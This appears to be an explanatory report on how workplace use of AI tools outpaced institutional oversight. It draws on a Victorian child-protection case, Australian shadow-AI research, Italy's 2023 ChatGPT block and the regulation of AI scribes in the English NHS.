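# When AI use runs ahead of the institutions that oversee it

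## What does it mean for AI use to run ahead of oversight?

AI use runs ahead of oversight when people work or study with AI tools and no one else checks how they use them. This became easy in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that anyone with a web browser could use. Staff and students could start the same day, but their hospitals, schools, courts, armed forces and companies usually needed much longer to decide what to allow.

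A case from the Australian state of Victoria illustrates the pattern. In December 2023 the state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing disclosed that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The court needed the report to decide whether a young child, whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, required protection. The father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, yet the report listed the doll among the "age-appropriate toys" it cited as evidence in the parents' favour. The worker's manager had read and approved the report. About a week later a departmental lawyer noticed the strange wording, and the department withdrew the report and sent a new one. The mistake did not change the outcome for the child.

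The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), then looked at the whole department. According to OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The department had no rule on when staff could use such tools and no technical barrier to them. Its logs recorded who had visited the site but not what they had typed.

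### Terms

*Oversight* means review before use, monitoring during use and correction after harm, by someone other than the user. The Victorian department had a little of this, since a manager read the report before it went out, but reading a report doesn't test the tool used to produce it.

*Grassroots adoption* is use that individual staff, students or units begin on their own initiative, before the institution decides. *Shadow AI* is the use of AI tools at work that the organisation has not approved. At work the two usually start out as the same thing and differ later. If an employer bans a tool and staff keep using it, that is still shadow AI but no longer grassroots adoption, because the institution has decided. The child protection worker had ordinary motives, to save time and to make the writing look more professional.

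An *unsafe default* is a setting, product or habit that carries avoidable risk and applies unless someone changes it. In September 2024, a physician who had left a hospital in Ontario, Canada, more than a year earlier installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool the hospital had not approved, on his own device. His personal calendar still held the invitation to a regular video meeting about liver patients. The tool joined the meeting without notice, recorded a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the participants. Nobody at the hospital had chosen this, but the invitation stayed valid until someone withdrew it. In *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario recommended making a virtual lobby the default, so that the host has to admit each participant by hand.

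*Lock-in* occurs when a practice becomes much harder to change than it was at the start, for instance because contracts and training have come to depend on it. A late rule may leave such a practice in place. *Ratification* is a late rule that approves existing practice instead of changing it, and *grandfathering* is a legal exemption for products already in use when a rule takes effect. An institution can also offer an *approved alternative*, a tool it has vetted, in place of the unapproved ones.

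Oversight has *caught up* when an enforceable duty is in force and covers most actual use, and someone other than the user checks compliance. OVIC's compliance notice of September 2024 came close to this for child protection staff. It required the department to forbid them to use web-based AI text tools, to block 15 named tools and scan for new ones until 5 November 2026, and to send OVIC four reports on how well the measures worked. The notice did not cover the rest of the department, where many of the 900 visitors presumably worked. Employees there had written guidance, which OVIC considered broadly sound.

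### Three routes into use

AI can enter an institution through its staff, on orders from its leaders, or through a vendor. The route determines what oversight is missing afterwards.

When staff adopt a tool on their own initiative, the institution has trouble seeing that they use it. The Victorian department, for example, could count visits to a website and little else. When a minister, a commander or a chief executive orders staff to use AI, the institution knows about the use from the first day and may have contracts and user counts to prove it. But it may lack a reviewer who is independent of the person who gave the order, or time for a review before the deadline.

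Vendors bring AI into an institution when they switch on new features in software it has already approved. The reviewers looked at the product without those features. The Victorian notice illustrates how this makes rules harder to write. A list of websites to block covered ChatGPT and its rivals, but Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside office software, needed a separate order. OVIC left AI features inside common search engines off the blocking list, so a child protection worker who could not reach ChatGPT might still see AI-written text at the top of a search page.

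A real episode can involve more than one route. At the Ontario hospital, one physician installed the tool, but the vendor's software did the joining, recording and emailing.

### Speed, knowledge and power

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the *pacing problem* as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, and traces the idea to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, among others. As a result, some technologies fall under rules that lawmakers wrote for earlier technologies, and others fall under no meaningful rules.

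Part of the slowness is procedural. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how American agencies must take even routine rules through cost-benefit analysis, executive review and public comment, and draft them with future lawsuits in mind. A rule against one form of digital deception may be useless by the time it takes effect.

The *Collingridge dilemma* is a different claim, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*: people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about the harms and are able to change the technology. Early on they can change it, but they know too little to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but changing the technology is by then "costly and slow", in Collingridge's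 words (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time these problems were clear, too much else depended on the car. Late changes are also politically difficult because, as the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology in wide use has gathered groups with an interest in keeping it.

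The pacing problem concerns speed, while the Collingridge dilemma concerns knowledge and power. Some writers conflate them. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) cites Collingridge's book as a source for the pacing problem. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Thierer, 2018) argues that the dilemma merely restates the pacing problem, with more stress on social forces and an implied preference for early control.

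But faster lawmaking would solve only one of these two problems. A parliament that could pass any rule overnight would have no pacing problem, but in a technology's first year it would still not know which rule to pass. The US Congress was in roughly this position in 1986, when it passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against hackers while most people were still unfamiliar with computers. In 1996 Congress widened the act to cover nearly every machine on the internet. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" could then be read to cover an office worker who checked private email against company policy, and the Supreme Court did not narrow that reading until 2021. Dickinson tells the story as a warning against hasty legislation, but it also suggests that a lack of speed and a lack of foresight are separate problems.

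The pacing problem makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, as Carvão and colleagues note, presumably because a slow institution uses up the time when change is easy. Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out when applying it to AI.

The dilemma is more severe when the harm is new. A new technology can carry a familiar kind of risk, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* places most of the major successes of environmental, health and safety regulation over forty years in that category. Croy similarly argues that nobody could forecast the consequences of the automobile in 1908, but that forecasting those of the electric car in 1990 was much easier. Much unapproved AI use resembles the case of the electric car. Nobody had to know how language models would develop to see that typing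 a child's name into an outside company's website discloses it. The flattering paragraph about the doll was harder to predict. The Victorian department had little need of more science to foresee the disclosure, but it lacked rules and a view of what its staff were doing.

### The parts of a lag

*Governance lag* is the time between a measurable change in AI use and an institutional response able to deal with it. This report takes the term from *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an article about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. Liu divides the lag into parts that carry over well to chatbots. *Observational lag* is the time before the institution can reliably see the use. *Institutional lag* is the time between seeing the use and acting on it. Liu adds a *distributive lag*, the delay before support reaches workers or regions that lose out, which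 matters more for factory robots than for a hospital trying to find out who uses a transcription tool. The parts often follow one another, but they can overlap.

Liu also specifies that a lag ends when an institution changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations alone do not end a lag.

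The Victorian dates show how the test works. The department's first reported case came 13 months after the release of ChatGPT. OVIC opened a formal investigation three months later, in March 2024, which makes the lag 16 months by Liu's measure. It issued a binding notice in September 2024, at 22 months. The later date is better for judging whether oversight had caught up, since an investigation does not yet oblige anyone to change anything. Both figures count from ChatGPT's release, the earliest possible start, because nobody knows when the first employee logged in. In September 2024, OVIC found that the department still had almost no visibility of how staff used these tools, so the observational lag had not really closed even then.

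### Measuring the gap

A lag in months leaves out how many people were using the tool in the meantime, and how many of them the rule reached when it came. Liu warns that a sector may respond quickly to the deployments it can see and still lag badly if it sees only a small share of them. *Coverage* is the share of actual use that a rule reaches in practice. *Unreviewed use* is the use that no rule or review reaches, added up over time. On a graph it is the area between the curve of use and the curve of covered use:

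U = ∫ u(t) × (1 − c(t)) dt, from month 0 to month T

Here u(t) is the number of users at time t, c(t) is coverage at that time, and T is the month the count ends. The result is in user-months, so one person using AI without review for one month adds one.

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 clinicians, the number using AI rises steadily by 25 a month, from zero to 600 (60%) over 24 months. With no rule, all of this use goes unreviewed, and the total is the area of a triangle, ½ × 24 × 600 = 7,200 user-months. If a rule covering half of all use arrives at month 18, when 450 clinicians are using AI, the last six months account for 6 × (450 + 600) ÷ 2 = 3,150 user-months. The rule covers 1,575 of these, so 5,625 of the original 7,200 stay unreviewed.

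| Rule starts | Coverage | Use after the start | Covered use | Unreviewed use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | none | none | 0 | 7,200 |
| Month 18 | 50% | 3,150 | 1,575 | 5,625 |
| Month 12 | 50% | 5,400 | 2,700 | 4,500 |
| Month 18 | 90% | 3,150 | 2,835 | 4,365 |

Introducing the half-coverage rule six months earlier saves 1,125 user-months, while keeping the late date and raising coverage to 90% saves 1,260. A later rule with wide coverage can therefore save more user-months than an earlier one with narrow coverage.

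The late rule's advantage is small and depends on when the counting stops. It needs to cover about 86% of use to match the early rule by month 24, and even at 90% it does better only from the final month. After that its lead grows fast. If use stays at 600 clinicians, the early, narrower rule leaves 300 of them unreviewed every month, and the late, wider rule leaves 60. Waiting has no benefit in itself, since a rule with 90% coverage at month 12 would leave only 2,340 user-months unreviewed. But spending six months on making a rule reach people can do more good than issuing a quick memo.

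In practice, the hard part is measuring use, because some of it is shadow AI, which the institution does not see. The Victorian figure of 13% counts people who opened a website. Some of them may never have used it for work, and the figure may miss others who used their own phones.

### What the measure leaves out

The total counts every user-month equally, so a month in which someone turns dot points into paragraphs adds as much as the month of the doll. A low total can therefore include a grave case, and a high one may consist mostly of trivial use. The total also leaves out benefits, so a ban lowers unreviewed use whether it stops harmless, useful work or dangerous work.

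Negligence law, privacy law and professional duties apply to unreviewed AI use from the first day, whether or not anyone has written a rule about AI. Dickinson argues against new legislation on the grounds that the general law of harm, contract and fraud already governs new technology, and that hurried statutes tend to entrench large companies and freeze early designs. The Victorian case partly supports this argument. OVIC needed no AI statute to find the department in serious breach of two existing privacy principles, which require reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) warns that entering personal information into public AI tools may also breach existing principles on disclosure and on sending data out of the state.

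But general law mostly works after the fact, and only if somebody notices the problem. In Victoria, a lawyer noticed because she or he happened to read an oddly worded report on the day of a hearing. The department had thought its acceptable-use policy and online courses on privacy and security were sufficient controls, but OVIC responded that staff could not be expected to learn how to handle a tool like ChatGPT from general material. The Ontario physician had completed his hospital's privacy training in 2021 and 2022, but it had not covered AI tools.

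## Why do people start before the rules exist, and do bans stop them?

The Victorian child protection worker wanted to save time and sound more professional. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) found similar motives in organisations with much stricter security duties. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the researchers, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian operators of critical infrastructure (ten in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications). Australian law already requires such operators to manage security risks and report cyber incidents, but interviewees at 26 of the 27 described unapproved AI use as common.

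### Why staff do not wait

Staff mostly used the tools to draft reports and emails, summarise documents and look up regulations. Interviewees said the tools helped people meet deadlines, cost little or nothing and were already on everyone's phone. The employer's own systems were often worse. Some databases dated from the 1980s, and staff whose data did not fit the approved tools looked for others.

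Budgeting explains much of the delay on the employer's side. An employee can open a chatbot in a minute, but some operators plan their spending in five-year cycles, and one interviewee described regulatory cycles of four years. A tool that nobody foresaw when the plan was written may have to wait for the next plan. Some managers knew about the unapproved use and tolerated it in the meantime. One expected to block public tools only after giving staff a company version. Part of the delay was therefore a choice, since these managers preferred unapproved use to lost productivity.

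Where leaders talked enthusiastically about AI, staff took this as permission to experiment, even if the organisation had no rules yet. This is still grassroots adoption, since executives did not order it, but employees who have heard their chief executive praise AI will probably not think chatbots are forbidden.

Vendors also switched on AI features in software that the operators had already approved. Staff tried the new features, and security teams had to catch up. Administrators who had the right to install anything sometimes installed AI tools without asking. Few operators had training on unapproved use, so employees judged for themselves what was acceptable.

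Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues chose not to count how many interviewees mentioned each cause, so their study cannot rank the causes. But bad intent is an unlikely explanation, because interviewees consistently said that people were trying to get their work done and often did not know what counted as sensitive information.

### How assurance erodes

An operator must be able to use records to show regulators that its systems are under control. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call the gradual loss of this ability *assurance erosion* and describe three ways it happens.

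In a *boundary bypass*, staff send information to an outside tool, beyond the systems the operator monitors. Interviewees' examples included engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions. At one operator, software for detecting leaks of sensitive data raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

*Unassessed capability expansion* happens inside approved software, when a vendor adds an AI feature or staff use an existing one in a way nobody has reviewed. One interviewee worried that an assistant could work out a colleague's salary by combining files that the employee using it was allowed to open, without breaking any access rule. Access controls protect individual files but do little to stop someone from drawing conclusions from many of them together.

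The third way is a *loss of observability*. Technically skilled staff build or install AI systems outside the approval process, often without logs. If a mistake turns up in a report, the operator may not be able to tell which data or tool produced it. One interviewee said that colleagues were building their own document-search systems, and that management heard of them only when the builders wanted to share them.

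No interviewee reported a major incident, but there were smaller ones, including a privacy breach in which staff shared code containing personal information. Several organisations treated the lack of serious harm as a reason to leave unapproved use alone. That is a weak reason, because an organisation that cannot see how its staff use AI will also have trouble tracing harm to that use.

The same caution applies to the finding that nobody had seen unapproved *agents*, AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Interviewees described the use as ordinary chat. But the home-made search systems had also gone unnoticed for a while, and by November 2026 *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) was describing agents that run on company laptops and often aren't listed in any inventory.

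### Use that outlasts the first rule

Unapproved use generally began before the operators had policies, and it continued after they offered approved tools. "By the time we put those policies in place, people were already using ChatGPT", one interviewee said, adding that the inertia had continued. The approved tool was usually Microsoft Copilot. Managers thought it reduced the risk, but some staff also kept using public tools, particularly where they found the approved one less capable or harder to get.

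The only operator that reported no unapproved use had blocked public AI tools soon after ChatGPT became popular, before it had an approved tool to offer. This is the best evidence in the study for an early ban, which could plausibly work because employees who have never used a chatbot at work have no habit to give up. But it comes from one organisation, and the interviewee said only that the operator had *observed* no use. Blocking a tool on the company network also removes the log entries that would show employees using it, so if some employees switched to their phones, the operator would not see it.

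The study has other limits. More than half of the interviewees were executives or senior managers, and all of them spoke for their organisations. Their estimates, such as one that 80 or 90% of people used unapproved AI, are impressions. The researchers did not interview frontline staff about their own habits. Operators in other countries, or in sectors such as health and finance, may also differ.

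### How common is it?

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a project of the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. The results on work come from more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events* page). Fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), so the figures are almost two years old.

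About 58% of employees used AI at work at least every few months. Of these, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of AI users used both. This fits the Australian interviewees' impression that people often use approved tools alongside public ones.

Among surveyed employees who used AI, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 48% had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public tool. About 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI. These figures include people who did these things only rarely, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that people tend to understate their own misconduct even in an anonymous survey.

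Not all of this was defiance, since 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Almost half worried about being left behind if they did not use it. Employees with AI training were more likely to use AI carelessly or inappropriately than those without (63% against 46%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that keen early users formed their habits before any guidelines existed.

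The survey also compares employees by the kind of policy they believed their employer had. The last column gives the share who reported breaches such as uploading company information to public tools.

| Employer's policy on generative AI, as reported by employees | Share of employees | Share reporting breaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance on use | 41% | 56% |
| Ban | 6% | 67% |
| No policy | 34% | 33% |
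| Don't know | 19% | 38% |

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that outright bans may be ineffective, but the pattern is a correlation and has several other possible explanations. An employer may ban AI because staff have already uploaded something they shouldn't have. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung did this in 2023, after employees put sensitive source code into a public chatbot. Staff at workplaces without a policy may also report fewer violations because they have no rule to break, although this matters less for uploads, which people can report whether or not a rule forbids them.

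A further problem is that only people who use AI were asked about breaches, so the comparison leaves out anyone whom a ban stopped completely. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people with no policy, 600 might use AI, and if 33% of them commit breaches, that is 198 people. If a ban reduces the number of users to 200 and 67% of them commit breaches, the total falls to 134, even though the rate has roughly doubled. At these rates, a ban has to cut the number of users by just over half before it reduces the number of people committing breaches.

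The survey can't show whether real bans cut use that much, but they do seem to deter some people. Among employees who did not use AI at work, 14% said one reason was that the tools were not approved or not allowed.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

A better test would compare people who suddenly lost a tool they were using with similar people who kept it. Italy provided one in 2023, when its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks to keep out children under 13 and letting users object to the use of their data for training. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the block came without warning. People therefore had no time to prepare, which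 makes before-and-after comparisons more reliable.

The best-known result is that Italian programmers' output fell by about half after Italy banned ChatGPT. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that a developer publishes, in the first two working days after the ban, and only for users who listed an organisation on their profile. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

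The same two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compares the activity of more than 36,000 GitHub users in the four working days before the block and the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, although Italian users closed fewer *issues*, the entries in which programmers track bugs and tasks. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the block, possibly because they had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

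In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. Using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, they found that losing ChatGPT lowered developers' productivity by 6.4% and their uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short to study software work, because people design, write, test and revise software over weeks. This seems a reasonable explanation for the different results, though the two studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output.

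There is clear evidence that people tried to get around the block. The simplest way was a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day and by about 21 points on average over the week, on a scale that Google adjusts for each country. They also found roughly a tenth more users of Tor *bridges*, unlisted entry points to a network that hides where a user is. The 2024 paper also reports a sudden jump in such activity. Neither measure shows how many people got back into ChatGPT, or what share of its Italian users they made up.

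Financial analysts in Italy did use AI less during the block, according to *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which applied tools that detect AI-written text to analysts' reports. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The negative effects were stronger for analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI-assisted work. These detectors make mistakes, but constant errors would not produce a drop that coincides with the block.

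Programmers probably had a better chance than analysts of getting around Italy's ban. Bertomeu and colleagues note that many programmers who contribute open-source code work for themselves or for small firms, while large companies often restrict what staff can do on their networks. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices. Programmers could also use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that still worked in Italy.

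So the block reduced use, at least among some office workers, and some work was lost as a result. The studies estimated the losses in code and forecasts, but not how much personal information the block kept out of ChatGPT, so they don't show whether the block was worthwhile.

### When does a ban buy time?

Many of the Australian interviewees doubted that strict blocking could work. Several warned that it would push staff onto personal devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all". Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition barely changes the risk. But the model's result depends on its assumptions, and the interviewees were mostly predicting what a ban would do. The case of the Italian analysts is evidence that a block can reduce use.

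An employer's ban is still unlikely to match Italy's results. OpenAI cut off the whole country, so people in Italy needed a VPN to use ChatGPT even on their phones. A company can usually block a website only on its own network and devices, so its employees can still open the site on their own phones. They only have to get the work onto the phone, and for a page of text, a photo of the screen is enough. A company ban is therefore likely to work better for large datasets and locked-down systems than for emails and reports, which made up much of the unapproved use in Australia.

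Whether a ban reduces unmonitored AI use also depends on how much use the employer monitored before. Suppose that 600 employees use public AI tools, and that the employer monitors 500 of them and follows up on problems. After a ban, 400 people stop, while the other 200 keep using the tools on their phones, where the employer can't monitor them. Total use has fallen by two thirds, but the number of unmonitored users has doubled from 100 to 200. If the employer had monitored only 200 people at the start, the same ban would have halved the number of unmonitored users, from 400 to 200.

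The argument against bans is therefore strongest for employers with good monitoring, but many have little. Among the Australian operators, monitoring was more common than blocking, and some preferred it because it let them talk to staff. Yet they often knew only that someone had used a tool, not what for. An employer that knows so little loses less oversight through a ban than it might think.

A ban on one AI product is easier to obey than a ban on all of them. Every operator in the Australian study blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, after government advice. The study doesn't measure compliance, but staff had little reason to get around the block, because other chatbots could do the same work. A general ban with no approved alternative requires employees to give up the benefit entirely. One interviewee told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that staff who get no tools from their employer will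 find their own.

Some operators therefore offered an approved tool first and blocked public ones afterwards. Staff then have an alternative when the block arrives, but unreviewed use continues in the meantime and habits form, which the early-blocking operator seems to have avoided. An early ban makes more sense if the employer can vet an alternative within weeks or a few months. If the alternative has to wait for the next five-year budget, staff have years to find a way around the ban.

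A ban also has to give someone a task to finish. The Garante told OpenAI to report within 20 days on what it had done to comply, and the service came back after four weeks with specific changes. Those changes dealt only with the matters the order covered, and the order gave Italian employers no rules for how their staff should use ChatGPT once it returned. An employer that bans a tool without starting a review will have the same decision to make when it lifts the ban, and will know less about what its staff do.

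Network logs alone cannot show whether a ban is working, because they miss use on private phones. Scans of the employer's own systems, such as those OVIC ordered in Victoria, miss it too. Anonymous surveys can fill part of this gap. More than 60% of the AI users surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues admitted that they had at some point avoided revealing their use at work.

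## What happened in hospitals and clinics?

Clinicians in England began using AI to write up consultations before the National Health Service (NHS) had rules for it. The tools, usually called *AI scribes* or *ambient voice technology*, record and transcribe the conversation with the patient, then draft a letter or a note for the medical record. Anil Mehta, a GP (family doctor) in Ilford who supports the technology, told Sky News (2025) that he spent 30% of his week on paperwork.

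Wes Streeting, the health secretary, said in early 2025 that he had heard "down the pub" about clinicians using scribes before their practice or hospital had caught up. He said he wasn't encouraging this but welcomed it as a sign that staff wanted change. Like the Australian executives who praised AI before they had a policy, he may have made early use seem acceptable. Sky News' *One in four GPs using AI at work* (2025) reported a survey of 1,005 British GPs, which found that a quarter used AI at work and that the vast majority had no training. The survey covered AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many GPs used scribes.

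### AI scribes in the English NHS

The first national guidance, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), came out on 27 April, almost 29 months after the release of ChatGPT. It encouraged hospitals and GP practices to adopt scribes and set standards for them. According to York's *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026* (2026), it also implied that any scribe that did more than transcribe was a medical device. York complains that this made tools the NHS had used for years non-compliant, with no warning to suppliers and no transition period. His firm sells compliance services to such suppliers, but he criticises the regulator as well as the NHS.

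Six weeks later, on 9 June, NHS England's chief clinical information officer wrote to NHS organisations that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice" and told the organisations to stop using them. The officer also wrote that several suppliers were approaching NHS organisations directly, and that many had not met basic standards. Doctors' initiative therefore accounts for only part of the early use, since vendors were also selling to them.

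The letter placed liability for a non-compliant scribe on the hospital trust, GP practice or individual clinician using it, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). David Wrigley of the British Medical Association responded that GPs lacked the technical knowledge to vet such products and that NHS England should do it for them.

SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent GPs, said that before using a scribe, a practice had to complete a data protection assessment and a clinical safety case, under a safety officer with specialist training. SSLMCs thought it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own officer. It advised practices to ask their regional health board for help, but many boards could not yet provide it consistently. A small practice could therefore be liable for a check it could not realistically carry out.

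### What Class I registration guaranteed

The June letter also required any scribe that summarises consultations to have at least *Class I* status as a medical device. British law sorts devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. An outside body must certify devices in Class IIa and above. The manufacturer of a Class I device, such as a bandage or an examination light, registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) without that certification.

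Class I registration did not prevent Annie, an AI tool that processes incoming documents, from generating false diagnoses for a London patient. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the patient, a healthy man in his twenties, was invited to an eye screening for diabetics. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but Annie's summary in his GP record described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and listed drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

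Although Annie isn't a scribe, it relied on the same safeguard, a human who reviews the draft. The reviewer noticed the mistake but, an NHS representative told Nolan, was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The NHS called it a one-off human error. Another NHS employee replied that such errors are fairly inevitable if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

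Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, told Nolan that summarising manipulates the original text and so gives the software a medical purpose. He thought many tools with Class I status should have had Class IIa, and some companies were rushing to apply for it.

### The registry and the regulator's guidance

On 16 January 2026, NHS England opened a national registry with 19 suppliers. To join, a supplier had to hold Class I registration, complete an assessment of its product's safety and security, and provide evidence of benefit in the NHS. But suppliers certified themselves. In the second version of its guidance, NHS England said it would carry out only "preliminary completion checks" and did not endorse any of the products. A hospital could therefore tell from a listing that the supplier had submitted its paperwork, but had to judge the quality of that paperwork itself.

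The launch announcement, NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), relied on a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. With an AI scribe, clinicians spent 23.5% more of their appointment time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. These substantial benefits help explain why the government moved from tolerating scribes to promoting them. Adoption had begun partly at the grassroots. By July 2026 the NHS had also told its organisations to introduce scribes "at pace", according to *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog.

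Then the MHRA published its own position on 29 July 2026, which differed from what the NHS had been telling suppliers.

| Date | Step | Position on scribes that summarise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 April 2025 | First NHS guidance | Probably medical devices |
| 9 June 2025 | NHS England's letter | Need at least Class I registration |
| 16 January 2026 | Supplier registry | Need Class I registration to be listed |
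| 29 July 2026 | MHRA guidance | Not medical devices if they only summarise for a clinician to review |

Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on its *intended purpose*, which is the use the manufacturer states in instructions, labels and advertising. A tool that only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters, or suggests codes for conditions the speakers mentioned is not a medical device, provided that a clinician reviews the output. A tool that orders tests by itself or suggests diagnoses is a medical device.

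Two of the MHRA's examples involve summarising tools with identical functions. Such a tool is not a medical device when the manufacturer presents it as administrative help, but it becomes one when the manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer doesn't exempt a product if its sales material makes medical claims, and the manufacturer has to reassess the product whenever it adds a function.

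### Clarification or retreat?

The MHRA describes the guidance as an explanation of existing law. Its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said that NHS organisations, suppliers and clinicians had been asking when ambient voice technologies count as medical devices, according to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026). In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the technology industry's trade body, techUK, agreed and welcomed the clarity.

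The Royal College of Physicians objected that the guidance departed from the NHS's earlier rules. It argued that a scribe does more than take dictation, because it selects what is important enough to include, and a doctor may later base a treatment on that selection. The college also expected that clinicians and hospitals would bear more of the responsibility for errors. It warned that weak regulation now could lead to a loss of confidence after an accident and a much harsher correction later. According to the BMJ's *AI scribes*, other doctors and patient advocates were dismayed that the guidance relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

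Both accounts are largely right, because they concern different rules. The law on medical devices dates from 2002 and did not change in July 2026. The MHRA decides what counts as a device, and NHS England had taken a broader view than the MHRA eventually did. But NHS England could still set conditions for its own registry, and had required every supplier to register. In the third version of its guidance, published on the same day as the MHRA's, NHS England asks for registration only "where applicable", as Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* explains. York notes that suppliers who registered because of the earlier rules may now be able to de-register.

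De-registration mainly reduces oversight of a tool after it goes into use. Class I devices never needed an outside check beforehand, but manufacturers had to monitor them and report serious incidents to the MHRA. A supplier that de-registers no longer has these duties under device law, though Bird & Bird, a law firm, stresses that suppliers and NHS organisations must still meet clinical safety standards whether or not the product is a device. In their joint letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the two agencies also tell hospital boards to have clear incident reporting and contracts that let them audit suppliers.

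For summarising tools, the July guidance therefore came close to ratifying a common practice, since it let the practice continue with fewer obligations on the manufacturer. The guidance may still change. A national commission on AI in healthcare published 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the government accepted all of them in October. The MHRA will consult in 2027 on which AI products should count as devices and which class they should be in, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

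### Errors and the safety investigation

A month after the MHRA's guidance, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) described errors that patients had reported to Healthwatch England. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. Another scribe recorded advice to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

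Such cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Healthwatch England collected 44 stories from people who chose to respond, one of whom found an AI-assisted letter more accurate than earlier ones. The watchdog says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes. Patients are also poorly placed to help check the notes. In Healthwatch's poll of 4,039 adults, nearly 90% of those with a recent appointment were unaware of a scribe being used. Many of their clinicians probably didn't use one, but others may have used one without mentioning it.

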